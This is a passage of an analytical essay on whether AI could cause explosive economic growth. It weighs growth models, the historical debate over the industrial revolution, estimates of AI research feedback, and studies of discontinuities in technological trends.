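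Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument is about that, and it assumes no technological progress. They used an estimate of the computing done by a human brain and the price of chips in 2023 to calculate that the hardware and electricity for one AI worker might cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested 20% of its output could grow by 30% a year. But estimates of the brain's computing are very uncertain, and they thought explosive growth looked unlikely at 2023 prices if the estimate was ten times higher. They expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would take a little over eight years for the price to fall tenfold and offset the higher estimate.

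Davidson similarly concludes that we should expect superexponential growth by default if capable AI systems arrive, because growth accelerated the last time labor could expand with output. These systems would take the place of people in Kremer's loop, since an economy could use extra output to build more of them.

### What could hold growth down

One objection is that growth depends on the tasks that machines can't do. Erdil and Besiroglu tested it with a model in which tasks are hard to substitute for one another. If AI makes every task except a fraction f extremely cheap, people move to the remaining tasks, and output rises by a factor of

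f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is negative, and more negative when the tasks are harder to substitute. With ρ at −2, which they consider pessimistic, output rises 8-fold if a quarter of tasks resist automation and 32-fold if a tenth do. To average 30% growth, the 8-fold increase has to happen within about eight years, and the 32-fold increase within about 13.

Bottlenecks therefore limit how far output can rise, but they don't rule out a few years of explosive growth. The calculation assumes an almost unlimited supply of AI labor for the automated tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers, far fewer than the calculation requires.

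Governments could also restrict AI. The authors think this would delay growth more than prevent it, because any country that didn't restrict AI would gain so much. They cite Britain, which tried to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving during the industrial revolution. People smuggled both out, and Britain had repealed the bans by the 1840s. But one case is weak evidence, and training the largest AI systems requires huge amounts of computing hardware, which is harder to hide than a blueprint.

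They also consider slow automation. If world output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years at a steady rate, growth would be about 12% a year, which is extraordinary but not explosive by their definition. They doubt that automation would take so long, and point out that the last tasks to be automated would give the largest boost, because those tasks would be holding everything else back.

Altogether, they assessed nine objections and gave each a probability of preventing explosive growth.

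| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or other inputs that can't expand quickly | 10–33% |
| Slow progress in automation | 10–33% |
| AI systems that don't reliably do what people want | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies didn't accelerate growth | 1–10% |
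| Physical limits | 1–10% |
| Statistics fail to record the growth | below 1%, in any sense that matters |

If the first four objections were independent, the chance that at least one of them prevented explosive growth would be between 34% and 80%. But Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are correlated. For example, if many AI systems working together are very good at solving problems, they will probably find ways around several bottlenecks.

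They conclude that, if AGI arrives this century, explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", which on their scale means 33–66%. They consider anything below 20% unreasonably low. In their introduction, they make the stronger claim that the odds of both widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 are about even. The two statements are consistent only if AGI this century is quite likely.

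Davidson's estimates of the probability of explosive growth by 2100 also vary within his report. His main conclusion puts it above 10%, based on at least a 30% chance that capable enough AI arrives in time and at least a one in three chance that explosive growth then follows. Elsewhere, he puts it at about 30%. He also finds stagnation highly plausible. Neither report treats growth theory as strong enough to settle the matter, and both rely on models in conditions that nobody has observed.

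### When the thing doing the research changes

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued more radically in his 2008 essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* that historical growth curves would be a poor guide to progress once an AI could redesign itself. Those curves show what people achieved by accumulating knowledge and tools while their brains stayed roughly the same. Such an AI would also change the intelligence producing the growth. Yudkowsky expected this process either to fizzle out or to explode, because progress would stay steady only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate.

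The same balance makes steady growth fragile in economic models. Yudkowsky is right that a trend produced by human researchers needn't continue after machines replace them, but that alone doesn't show whether growth would speed up or slow down. He also exaggerates how constant the research process has been. Writing, printing and digital networks changed how people stored ideas and worked together, and *From Grind to Grasp* points out that such changes can speed up progress even while each new improvement takes more work. Those earlier changes could serve as a reference class for AI, although none of them removed the need for human researchers.

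Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that friction will slow AI self-improvement, because more of the work will be repetitive or wasted as developers add AI agents and computing power. Progress would therefore look closer to linear than exponential. Anthropic, which develops these systems, says in *When AI builds itself* that AI is already speeding up the company's research but that full self-improvement has not arrived and "is not inevitable".

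### Measuring the feedback in AI research

Whether the process fizzles out or takes off depends on how strongly one round of improvement contributes to the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, divide this feedback into three steps. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Progress can accelerate without any growth in computing power or human staff if

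(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The return to research is the λ/φ of the semi-endogenous model. To calculate it, they use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and assume that research effort has also tripled each year, which gives a return of 1.

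The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures capability by combining results from many AI tests into one score. Historical data suggest that tripling the efficiency of algorithms raises the score by about seven points. The feedback would sustain itself if those seven points were enough to triple research effort again, which requires each point to increase effort by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each ECI point has actually raised productivity by about 9%. They base this on reports from Anthropic's staff that an AI model made them four times as productive, after the company's models had gained about 16 ECI points since February 2025, when there was no clear evidence of any benefit. At 9% per point, each round of feedback is only a little over half the size of the previous one on a logarithmic scale, so AI speeds up its own development, but by less each round. They think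 the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the feedback weaker still.

But they think the feedback has been getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so an average since early 2025 could be well below the current value. On the other hand, new algorithms may need more computing power to work well, and AI may run out of easy improvements. If a program already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. Progress could also accelerate in tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming, without spreading to the rest of the economy.

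Two of the paper's authors called these calculations "very loose" in a note published by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems (METR, 2026). They did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### The past inside the models

The reference class problem also applies to causal models, because their parameters come from past data. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research by dividing the past growth of algorithmic efficiency by the past growth of research effort. This method works only while progress is steady, so it would fail during a self-sustaining acceleration.

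The choice of record for estimating the return to research makes a large difference. The table changes only this return and keeps the paper's other assumptions. The first row uses Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for the American economy, and the other rows use estimates of AI progress that Cunningham and colleagues list.

| Record used | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
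|---|---|---|
| American economy | 0.32 | 48% |
| AI algorithms, improving 2.5-fold a year | 0.83 | 18% |
| AI algorithms, improving 3-fold a year | 1 | 15% |
| AI algorithms, improving 10-fold a year | 2.1 | 7% |

The estimated 9% would already be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration if the return in the last row is right, but far too low if the return in the first row is. The last row probably overstates the return, because the 10-fold estimate is more recent and research effort may have grown faster than the assumed threefold by then. Even so, whether AI progress appears to be approaching a takeoff depends partly on which past progress the forecaster measures.

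Erdil and Besiroglu's argument has a similar step. To estimate the chance of an unforeseen bottleneck, they note that growth has become about 30 times faster since the farming era and that one major bottleneck, population growth, appeared along the way. They use a version of Laplace's rule to estimate a 40% chance of another major bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold. They lowered this estimate after looking at specific bottlenecks, but it was initially based on a reference class with only one event.

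The causal approach still has an advantage, because its assumptions are easier to test separately. A forecaster who extends the trend in world output has to wait decades to learn whether the curve was right. AI companies could measure much sooner how much research effort a more capable model adds, and Cunningham and colleagues propose experiments to measure this. They also ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power.

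## Whether the industrial revolution broke the earlier trend

The single-trend view, on which growth speeds up whenever the world economy gets larger, implies that growth rates should have been rising slowly through the farming era, for thousands of years before 1800. The growth-mode view treats industry as a new mode, which implies that rates should have stayed roughly level until shortly before it began. Historians have poor evidence about most of those years, and even for eighteenth-century Britain, where the evidence is much better, their estimates of growth rates differ widely.

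### Garfinkel's two hypotheses

In 2020, Ben Garfinkel compared two accounts of this period in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. The first, which he calls the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, is Kremer's accelerating trend, running from the start of farming until the twentieth century. In the second, which he calls a phase transition, growth worked differently before and after the industrial revolution. Some barrier fell or some new feedback loop started, and a slow-growing economy became a fast-growing one within a few centuries. Garfinkel found the second account at least as consistent with the evidence as the first.

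Both accounts include a large acceleration around 1800, so a good fit to data that include it doesn't favor either. Garfinkel gives the example of an economy that doesn't grow before 1700 and then grows by 2% a year. Fitting g = s·y^B to its whole history gives a B well above zero, because the economy was larger in the years when it was growing. Kremer's estimate of 1.22 used data up to 1960, so one jump in growth might explain much of it. Roodman replied that this was unfair to Kremer, who had also checked whether the errors around his curve looked like independent random draws. Even so, the two accounts differ on growth before the industrial revolution.

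### How good the old population figures are

Estimates of world output for most of that time rest on population figures, many of which come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Kremer used it, and so did Hanson (2000) for the years after 10,000 BC. The two rival curves therefore share much of their early data, so neither curve's success is an independent check on those figures.

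Garfinkel traced Kremer's numbers for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. A historian writing in ACOUP's *Collections* (2023) describes works like the atlas as "mostly built on sand", though social scientists use them with confidence. According to Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), serious estimates of the Roman Empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, even though some Roman census figures survive. Estimates for the Americas in 1492 differ by a factor of twenty.

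Much of the evidence for acceleration before 1500 depends on the estimate of the world's population around AD 1. Paul Christiano explained why in his reply to Garfinkel in the comments. If the world's population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000-fold by AD 1. Starting from the four million people in Roodman's series, that would mean 52 billion people in Roman times, so growth must have been slower before AD 1 than after it.

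But if the usual figure for AD 0 is too low, and world population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth over the earlier 10,000 years, or about 400 million people by AD 0. That is high but not absurd, so growth might hardly have sped up at all. Christiano thought an error of this size quite likely, and provisionally accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are very weak evidence about acceleration.

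### What happens to the fit without the weak data

Garfinkel fitted the formula to population figures starting in 10,000 BC, adding later figures one at a time to see when B became clearly greater than zero. The answer depended on how he treated the early intervals, some of which are thousands of years long.

| How Garfinkel ran the fit | When B was clearly above zero |
|---|---|
| Every interval counts equally | only once the data reached about 1750 |
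| Longer intervals count more | for most end dates, including early ones |
| Longer intervals count more, leaving out 10,000 to 5000 BC | only around the industrial revolution |

The evidence for acceleration before the industrial revolution comes mostly from one interval, which roughly covers the first spread of farming. We can't use it to decide between the two accounts, because someone who believes in growth modes also expects growth to have been slower before farming spread.

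With data up to 1700, Garfinkel's range for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero but excludes 1, the value in Kremer's simplest model. Roodman objected that 1 was the wrong value to test, because any B above zero means accelerating growth. His own estimate was 0.55. Garfinkel agreed, and said that with perfect data he would count the record as consistent with the hypothesis if B was not significantly below 0.5, which is almost exactly where his range ends. He had used ordinary random errors rather than letting each shock affect later growth, as Roodman did, so a better test might move the range either way.

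He also found that an exponential curve fits the figures from 5000 BC until a couple of centuries before the industrial revolution better than a hyperbola with a B of 1. That result may partly reflect an assumption built into the figures, which would make it weaker evidence for a separate farming mode than a fit to measurements. According to Book and Sword's post, McEvedy and Jones tended to assume that population grows exponentially and chose their numbers to match. The same problem affects the farming mode in Hanson's model. Garfinkel called many of these figures close to "armchair guesses" and gave his regressions little weight.

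He trusted archaeology somewhat more. Researchers have estimated past populations in China and other regions by counting and radiocarbon-dating remains such as bones and charcoal. Many of their graphs show a sharp burst of growth followed by flat or falling numbers, and the researchers often attribute the burst to the start of intensive farming. Over the few thousand years around such a burst, the population grew about as fast as it is usually estimated to have grown from AD 1 to 1500, so growth in that later period may not have been unusually fast.

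Christiano doubted that this method can track growth while people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. He also noticed that the supposed turning point was a different event in each region, and suspected that researchers had chosen it after seeing where the curve rose. Garfinkel wasn't sure whether "intensive agriculture" had a definition independent of population growth. He thought there was about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data were practically useless for this question.

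### Breaks or noise

With the early data this weak, much depends on which account seemed more plausible beforehand. Christiano started from the single trend because it is simpler. Three exponentials require a growth rate for each period and dates for the changes between them. Even someone who finds three exponentials as plausible in general as a single curve has to spread that belief over many combinations of rates and dates. Each combination therefore starts with a lower probability and has to fit the data better than the single curve to end up more probable.

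He also warned that random variation can look like a break. He had fitted curves to histories simulated from several models in which growth accelerates smoothly apart from large random shocks. Two unrelated curves joined end to end often fitted these histories well, even though nothing in the model had changed at the join. For example, a plague followed by a recovery can look like the end of one era and the start of another.

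Christiano's other main argument was that growth after 1500, where the data are best, looks like continuous acceleration and fits three exponentials very badly. Garfinkel did not accept this as evidence against a phase transition. He saw no reason why the middle of a transition should look like a sum of two exponentials, especially for the whole world, where new methods spread unevenly. The arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas also raised populations in Europe and Asia after 1500, which may have been a one-off boost rather than part of any trend. (And the data are still not very good. He recalled that estimates of China's population made as late as the 1970s differed by up to 15%.)

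Garfinkel's regressions treated years or intervals as the units of evidence, whereas Christiano counted doublings of output and expected growth to speed up about once every few doublings. By his count, several thousand years of flat growth in the early farming era contain only a few doublings, so they are weak evidence against acceleration.

### The case for a changed process

Garfinkel leaned towards a phase transition mostly because of historical evidence about how people lived and worked, rather than growth figures. Before the industrial revolution, people got nearly all their energy from plants, which they ate, fed to animals or burned. They also used wind and water, but could not store that energy or send it elsewhere. Most people worked on farms and could not read, and organized research contributed almost nothing to growth. Garfinkel found it suspicious that, in Kremer's explanation,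 all these differences are secondary to population size.

Garfinkel, like Erdil, points to China, which had perhaps thirty times as many people as Britain and similarly advanced technology, but which historians usually think made negligible technological progress during Britain's industrial revolution. China's population more than doubled in the eighteenth century. This looks like acceleration in the world totals, but it came largely from planting American crops on poor land and from expanding markets. By one set of estimates he cites, Chinese industry shrank by half between 1600 and 1840, and real income per person fell by about a quarter. New ideas may therefore have little to do with a century of fast population growth.

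In modern countries, barriers other than a small population can hold growth down for decades. South Korea's economy, for example, may have grown ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their separate history. Garfinkel reasoned that if bad institutions can slow one country's growth that much, similar barriers could have held back every country before 1700.

Christiano replied that a long list of differences makes a sudden break less likely. If energy, literacy, law and science all affect growth but change at different times, their combined effect should be gradual. A sudden break would require them to change together, and the list gives no reason to expect that. Garfinkel answered that they did change within the same few centuries, and that some of the changes caused others.

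He gave the example of economic historian Robert Allen's account, in which trade made England richer and its wages unusually high. Employers therefore had a reason to pay for labor-saving machines, and England had cheap coal to run them. Growing experience with machines then made research worth paying for, and growth continued after the gains from trade ran out. This account is plausible, but it begins with a trade boom that had already raised growth, and Christiano said he mostly wanted to forecast an acceleration before the supposed tipping point.

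China's stagnation did not change his mind either. He replied that a delay of 500 years is well within the normal range for a model as noisy as Roodman's, so China might have started growing rapidly again a few centuries later. This reply is consistent, but a model that allows delays of 500 years fits almost any date for the industrial revolution, so the actual date is only weak evidence for the model.

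By the end of the exchange, Garfinkel described the two accounts as "at least comparably plausible". The exchange gives good reasons to distrust the old data, but its arguments about plausibility are less conclusive because they depend on how much weight to give a simple formula against a complicated history.

### How historians shrank Britain's acceleration

*The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* (Wrigley 2003) describes how estimates of British economic growth in this period changed. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole made the first determined effort to measure the growth of the whole economy in a 1962 book. They found that output per person after 1785 grew at more than three times its average rate for the rest of the eighteenth century. Two decades later, Nicholas Crafts reviewed the evidence and concluded that this spurt was an illusion.

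| Period | Crafts's estimate of yearly growth in British output per person |
|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.31% |
| 1760–1780 | 0.01% |
| 1780–1801 | 0.35% |
| 1801–1831 | 0.52% |

Between 1760 and 1831, output per person rose by 87% in Deane and Cole's estimates but by only 29% in Crafts's.

Much of the dispute, to which C. Knick Harley also contributed, was about how much weight to give cotton and iron. Historians measure total industrial growth by averaging the growth of different industries, weighting each by its size. If cotton output grows by 8% a year and all other industries grow by 1%, industry as a whole grows by 2.4% when cotton has a weight of 20%, but by only 1.35% when it has a weight of 5%. Cotton was small in the 1770s and very large by the 1830s, so giving it too much weight in the early decades dates the acceleration too early and makes it look too sharp. Crafts and Harley gave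 the fast-growing industries less weight while they were still small.

Cotton spinning changed just as abruptly in both sets of estimates, despite their different weights. In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, the economic historian Anton Howes made the related point that an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 might barely have affected measured output, because most of the economy was farming.

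The slower growth rates also don't eliminate the acceleration. Historians agree fairly well about the size of the British economy in the mid-nineteenth century, so if it grew more slowly before then, it must have started larger. Wrigley calculates that, on Crafts's figures, British output in 1760 was about 60% greater than Deane and Cole had estimated. Some of the growth they dated to the industrial revolution must therefore have happened earlier.

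In Crafts's estimates, growth in total output still nearly doubled, from 0.69% a year in 1700–1760 to 1.32% in 1780–1801. Most of the increase came from faster population growth. Kremer, Roodman and Hanson all modeled total output, so Crafts's revision is less of a problem for their models than the per-person figures suggest.

The table also shows that a forecaster in 1780 who extrapolated from the previous twenty years would have predicted almost no growth in output per person. The closest reference class available to Adam Smith contained only the Netherlands, and was no more encouraging. Wrigley explains that Smith saw Britain as following the Dutch, who had urbanized and moved workers out of farming about a century earlier. In 1700, 34% of Dutch people lived in towns of at least 5,000 people, more than the 27.5% in England a hundred years later. But the Dutch economy then stopped advancing,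 and the urban share had fallen to 29.5% by 1800.

### When productivity began to rise

Historians have since extended their estimates back to the Middle Ages. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published a series in 2015 that shows slow but steady growth in British output per person from 1270. Bouscasse and colleagues instead find no productivity growth in England before 1600. Both can be partly right, because output per person can rise without better technology when a plague leaves more land for each survivor.

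Bouscasse and colleagues use this effect to separate productivity from changes in population. Between 1300 and 1450, the Black Death and later plagues halved England's population, and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had risen in that time, wages should have been higher in 1630 than in 1300. During the seventeenth century, wages began to rise above their earlier level for the same population.

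The calculation for a simple economy with only land and labor is

productivity = constant × wage × population^(land's share)

where land's share measures how much output depends on land. Suppose it is one half. If the population quadruples and wages stay the same, productivity must have doubled, since otherwise the crowding would have cut wages in half. The full model adds capital and lets the importance of land change after 1760.

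Without that last adjustment, Bouscasse and colleagues find a much larger jump in productivity growth in 1810. As steam engines spread, producing energy required less land. Land rents rose only modestly after 1760 while labor and capital grew enormously, so they infer that land was becoming much less important. The smaller jump leaves out the part of the change that came from escaping dependence on land, which is the kind of barrier Garfinkel had in mind, so it isn't evidence that little changed.

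The estimates have also changed between versions of the same paper. Bouscasse and colleagues put the second acceleration after 1810 in their 2021 draft, moved it to about 1770 in 2023, and later moved it back to after 1810.

| Draft | First phase, per decade | Second phase, per decade |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 4%, 1600–1810 | rapid acceleration after 1810 |
| March 2023 | 3%, 1600–1760 | 6%, from 1770 |
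| September 2024 | 2%, 1600–1800 | 5%, 1810–1860 |

All three drafts put the start of growth at 1600 and find a later acceleration. But the estimated growth rate before that acceleration halved between the first draft and the third, and the estimated date of the acceleration moved by about 40 years in each direction. Philippon's additive model also needs breaks around 1650 and 1830. It seems fairly safe to say that English productivity growth sped up twice, but the decade of the second speedup is much less certain.

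Gregory Clark's series, which uses a different method, implies that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500, and Allen estimates that agricultural productivity rose 162% over the same period. Clark's figures are hard to reconcile with other evidence, and he admitted that their swings would be "quite inexplicable" unless they were measurement error.

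The start of growth in 1600 is probably harder to reconcile with a single trend than the later acceleration is, because a change from zero to 2% per decade looks like a break. But Bouscasse and colleagues note that the tiny growth rate implied by Kremer's population figures for 1200 to 1500 is also within their margin of error. Their estimate of zero is therefore compatible with slow, gradually rising growth.

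They also find that population responded slowly to income. Doubling real incomes raised population growth by only about 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, so half of the losses from a plague remained more than a century later. Kremer's simplest model assumes that population immediately grows enough to cancel any rise in income. That may be a reasonable approximation over thousands of years, but it is a poor one for the period in dispute, 1600 to 1800.

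### Britain and the world

The industrial revolution looks much sharper in Britain than in the world as a whole. In Maddison's estimates, which Wrigley quotes, output per person in the United Kingdom rose by 87% between 1820 and 1870, from $1,707 to $3,191 in 1990 dollars. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, put the world average between about $450 and $700 for all of history before the industrial revolution, and at about $870 in 1870, only about a quarter above its earlier peak.

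Christiano used this difference to explain how breaks can appear in world data. Some region is usually growing faster than the rest, but it barely affects the total while it is small. By the time it is large enough to matter, it may be growing far faster than the world ever has.

To illustrate the delay, suppose annual growth in a region with 2% of world output suddenly rises from 0.2% to 2%, while the rest of the world continues to grow at 0.2%.

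| Years after the change | Region's share of world output | World growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.24% |
| 100 | 11% | 0.39% |
| 200 | 42% | 0.95% |
| 300 | 81% | 1.66% |

The region changed suddenly, but world growth rose gradually over three centuries. Someone who had only the world figures might reasonably conclude that growth had been speeding up as the economy got larger. A smooth world curve therefore doesn't rule out a sudden break in one region.

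Yet the same rise looks abrupt by earlier standards. At 0.2% a year, output takes about 350 years to double, so growth becomes seven times faster before output would have doubled once at the old rate. In this example, whether the world "broke" from its trend depends on whether one measures time in years or in doublings. Christiano thought something similar could happen with AI. If an automated part of the economy doubled every year or two, it would add about 5 percentage points to world growth when it reached a tenth of the economy, and a year or two later it would add about 10.

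AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports that the industrial revolution looks almost perfectly on trend when world output and its doubling time are both plotted on logarithmic scales. AI Impacts calls this analysis very crude and takes no considered view. These scales compress several thousand years of slow growth and two centuries of fast growth into similar lengths, so the deviation that Roodman's more careful test detected is hard to see by eye.

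### A sudden rise from an unchanged process

Even a perfectly measured jump in growth would not prove that the causes of growth had changed. In a model by Koppl and colleagues, people invent things in the same way for hundreds of thousands of years, yet a very long period of slow growth ends in a sudden takeoff.

They measure technology by M, the number of different kinds of goods. People can create a new good by modifying an existing one, as toolmakers did with axes, or by combining several, as when inventors put an engine on a glider and got an airplane. The number of new goods in each period is

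P × (α₁ × goods + α₂ × pairs + α₃ × triples + α₄ × sets of four)

Here P and the α's are constants that together determine the chance that an attempt produces something useful. This chance does not increase with the size of the combination, and the model excludes combinations of more than four.

The takeoff happens because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of goods. Ten goods can form 210 different sets of four, while forty goods can form 91,390, about 435 times as many. Even if each combination has only a tiny chance of success, people eventually have enough combinations to try that they produce many new goods.

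Once sets of four dominate, the number of new goods per period is roughly proportional to M⁴, so the percentage growth rate is proportional to M³. This corresponds to a B of about 3 in the formula g = s·y^B, where y is the number of goods. Each doubling takes an eighth as long as the one before. If one doubling took 7,000 years, the next three would take 875, about 109 and about 14 years. On a chart with linear axes, this looks like a flat line that suddenly turns upwards, even though growth follows the same rule throughout.

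The model partly supports the single-trend view, because it removes the need for a special cause around 1800. But it also counts against the idea that a single process must accelerate gently. With a B of 3 instead of Roodman's 0.55, a forecaster who looked only at recent growth would get far less warning of an acceleration.

The model shows that such a history is possible, but its fit to real data is weak evidence that it happened. Koppl and colleagues chose the model's settings to match world output since AD 1, and they took population from historical estimates instead of explaining it. The model also treats the world as a single economy, so it can't explain why Britain industrialized before the far larger China. Koppl and colleagues regard Britain's lead as largely accidental.

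The most doubtful assumption is that the chance of success, P, stays constant. Koppl and colleagues allow that rulers who seize wealth might lower it, and retell a Roman story in which the emperor kills the inventor of unbreakable glass to protect the value of his gold. They argue that takeoff still comes eventually if P is very low, but that may not be true if P keeps falling. If the easiest combinations come first and P falls as fast as M³ rises, variety will grow at a constant rate and never take off. Later research suggests that ideas get harder to find, though nobody knows how quickly this happened before 1800.

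### What better data could settle

Garfinkel and Christiano agree that world growth rose substantially between 1500 and 1900. Garfinkel is also fairly confident that the world grew far more between 1500 and 1800 than between 1200 and 1500, so the acceleration began before the factories. In England, the old relationship between population and wages broke down in the seventeenth century. A forecaster in 1800 with today's estimates would have known that productivity had been rising for two centuries, but could not have used those estimates to predict when growth would next speed up.

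Evidence is missing for the world between about 5000 BC and AD 1500. Christiano thought that China's population series was the only one in Garfinkel's collection that could be informative by itself, and he guessed that Roodman's model would fit it better than separate exponentials. Better dating of archaeological remains might make that guess testable for China or a few other regions. It would not recover the Roman Empire's missing census returns, so the uncertainty in estimates of world growth across AD 1 will probably remain larger than the acceleration researchers are trying to detect.

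Even perfect output figures would leave some of the dispute open, because both explanations can produce a long flat stretch and then a sudden rise: the unchanged process proposed by Koppl and colleagues, and the fall of a barrier proposed by Garfinkel. To tell them apart, historians would need evidence about how people made discoveries, such as whether inventors in 1750 drew on more existing tools or on a new way of doing research.

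The two accounts differ less in their implications for the future than the length of the argument suggests. Garfinkel thinks that if growth has jumped twice, that record alone should make at least one more jump more likely than not, though he expects a lower probability than the hyperbola gives. Roodman found episodic growth quite plausible and put significant weight on the possibility that all the episodes are in the past. Cold Takes still describes accelerating growth as a reasonable, though ambiguous, fit to the data. Christiano summed up his own forecast from history as "maybe, maybe not", and said this was why he mostly looked at what was happening in technology.

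## How well trends in technology and AI have held

World output is a single series with at most two great accelerations, so it can't show how often trends break in general. Technologies give forecasters many more cases to check, because records of speed, cost and size often go back decades or centuries. AI has a much shorter record, but the choice of which years to fit a trend to matters over seven years of AI data, as it does over several thousand years of world output.

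### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrived at once:

size in years = (new value − last value) / earlier yearly rate − years that actually passed

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new invention then takes it to 800. The 200-unit rise equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. It calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new value to be a real departure from it.

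The result depends on the earlier rate of progress, which researchers choose by judgment. They assume that a trend is linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and they usually don't search for a curve that fits better. If progress speeds up, they judge the first two jumps by the earlier rate, because a single jump might be a fluke. They use the faster rate from the third point on.

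Suppose the measure in the example keeps gaining 200 units every five years. If the old rate is still taken to be 2 units a year, 800 and 1,000 both count as 95-year discontinuities. The researchers then adopt the new rate of 40 units a year, so 1,200 doesn't count as a discontinuity, even though the measure is still rising twenty times as fast as it used to.

The method is therefore good at finding sudden jumps but can miss lasting changes in the rate of progress. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year before jet-propelled cars and by 164 afterwards. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more when it treated all the records as one linear trend. When it split them into several trends, it found four discontinuities, the largest of 25 years.

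### What AI Impacts found in 38 trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, including bridges, explosives and chess programs.

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Trends with a discontinuity of at least 10 years | 20 of 38 |
| Trends with one of at least 100 years | 15 of 38 |
| Trends with one that was both large and robust | 12 of 38 |
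| All discontinuities of at least 10 years | 88 |
| All discontinuities of at least 100 years | 39 |
| Large and robust discontinuities | 14 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) attributes those last 14 jumps to ten events, each of which advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at the old rate. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, advanced message speed by about 2,085 years of earlier progress, and nuclear weapons advanced energy per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years.

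The two AI trends in the study were smoother. The ratings of the best chess programs had no ten-year discontinuity between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012, did not produce one either, although AI Impacts had only two years of earlier contest results to compare it with.

For ships, the number of discontinuities depends almost entirely on the assumed curve. Measured against the usual linear or exponential trend, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships had eleven discontinuities of ten years or more between 1637 and 1876, and their weight had six. A hyperbolic curve removes all of them. The *Great Eastern*, a giant civilian steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. The industrial revolution raises the same disagreement on a larger scale and with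 much worse data. Even for ships, the data aren't enough to determine which curve to use.

### How rare are large jumps?

In its earlier page on AGI, AI Impacts wrote of an "extremely low base rate" of large discontinuities. That seems to conflict with finding a large and robust one in almost a third of the trends. Both can be right, because the frequency depends on what one counts:

| Question | Frequency of large, robust discontinuities |
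|---|---|
| Does a trend have at least one in the period studied? | 32% |
| Is a new data point one? | 1.4% |
| Does one happen in a given year? | about 0.1% per trend |

At 0.1% a year, the chance of a large jump in any particular decade is about 1%. A starting estimate of the chance that AI will ever have a large jump should be closer to 32%, but the estimate for a jump just as AI reaches human level should be much lower, since the jump would have to come at that particular time.

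The sample is also biased, because the researchers chose trends they expected to contain jumps. They therefore treat their results as a loose upper bound for technology in general. But they studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps in the rest.

They also left out cases where a measure starts from zero, such as the first machine of a new kind, because every measure has such a start. This matters for AI, since some people expect AGI to be the first of its kind. AI Impacts replies that an important new ability would also show up in some older and broader measure, such as how well people can turn resources into profit. That is plausible, but the other side expects a sudden rise in the broader measure.

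The type of measure may matter more than the average. Of the 39 large discontinuities, 32 were in features of products, such as the size of ships or the height of buildings. A tower can break a height record by a wide margin if someone is willing to pay for it. AI Impacts found no large discontinuities in the six measures that were closer to what a product is for, such as how much cotton a person could clean in a day. That is a small sample, but it suggests that the usefulness of AI may rise more smoothly than its score on any one test.

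### Forecasting the cost of 53 technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured how accurate trend forecasts would have been, which counting jumps doesn't show. They collected cost records for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and dozens of chemicals. For each past year, using only the costs known by then, they calculated the average yearly percentage change over the previous five years. They extended that trend for up to 20 years and compared it with actual costs. This gave 6,391 forecasts.

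Their model treats the cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year it changes by the average percentage plus a random shock, and later years start from wherever the shock left it. If the shocks are independent, the average squared error grows roughly in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes in the trend window. The τ comes from new shocks piling up. The τ²/m comes from having estimated the trend wrongly, an error that grows with every year the forecaster extends it.

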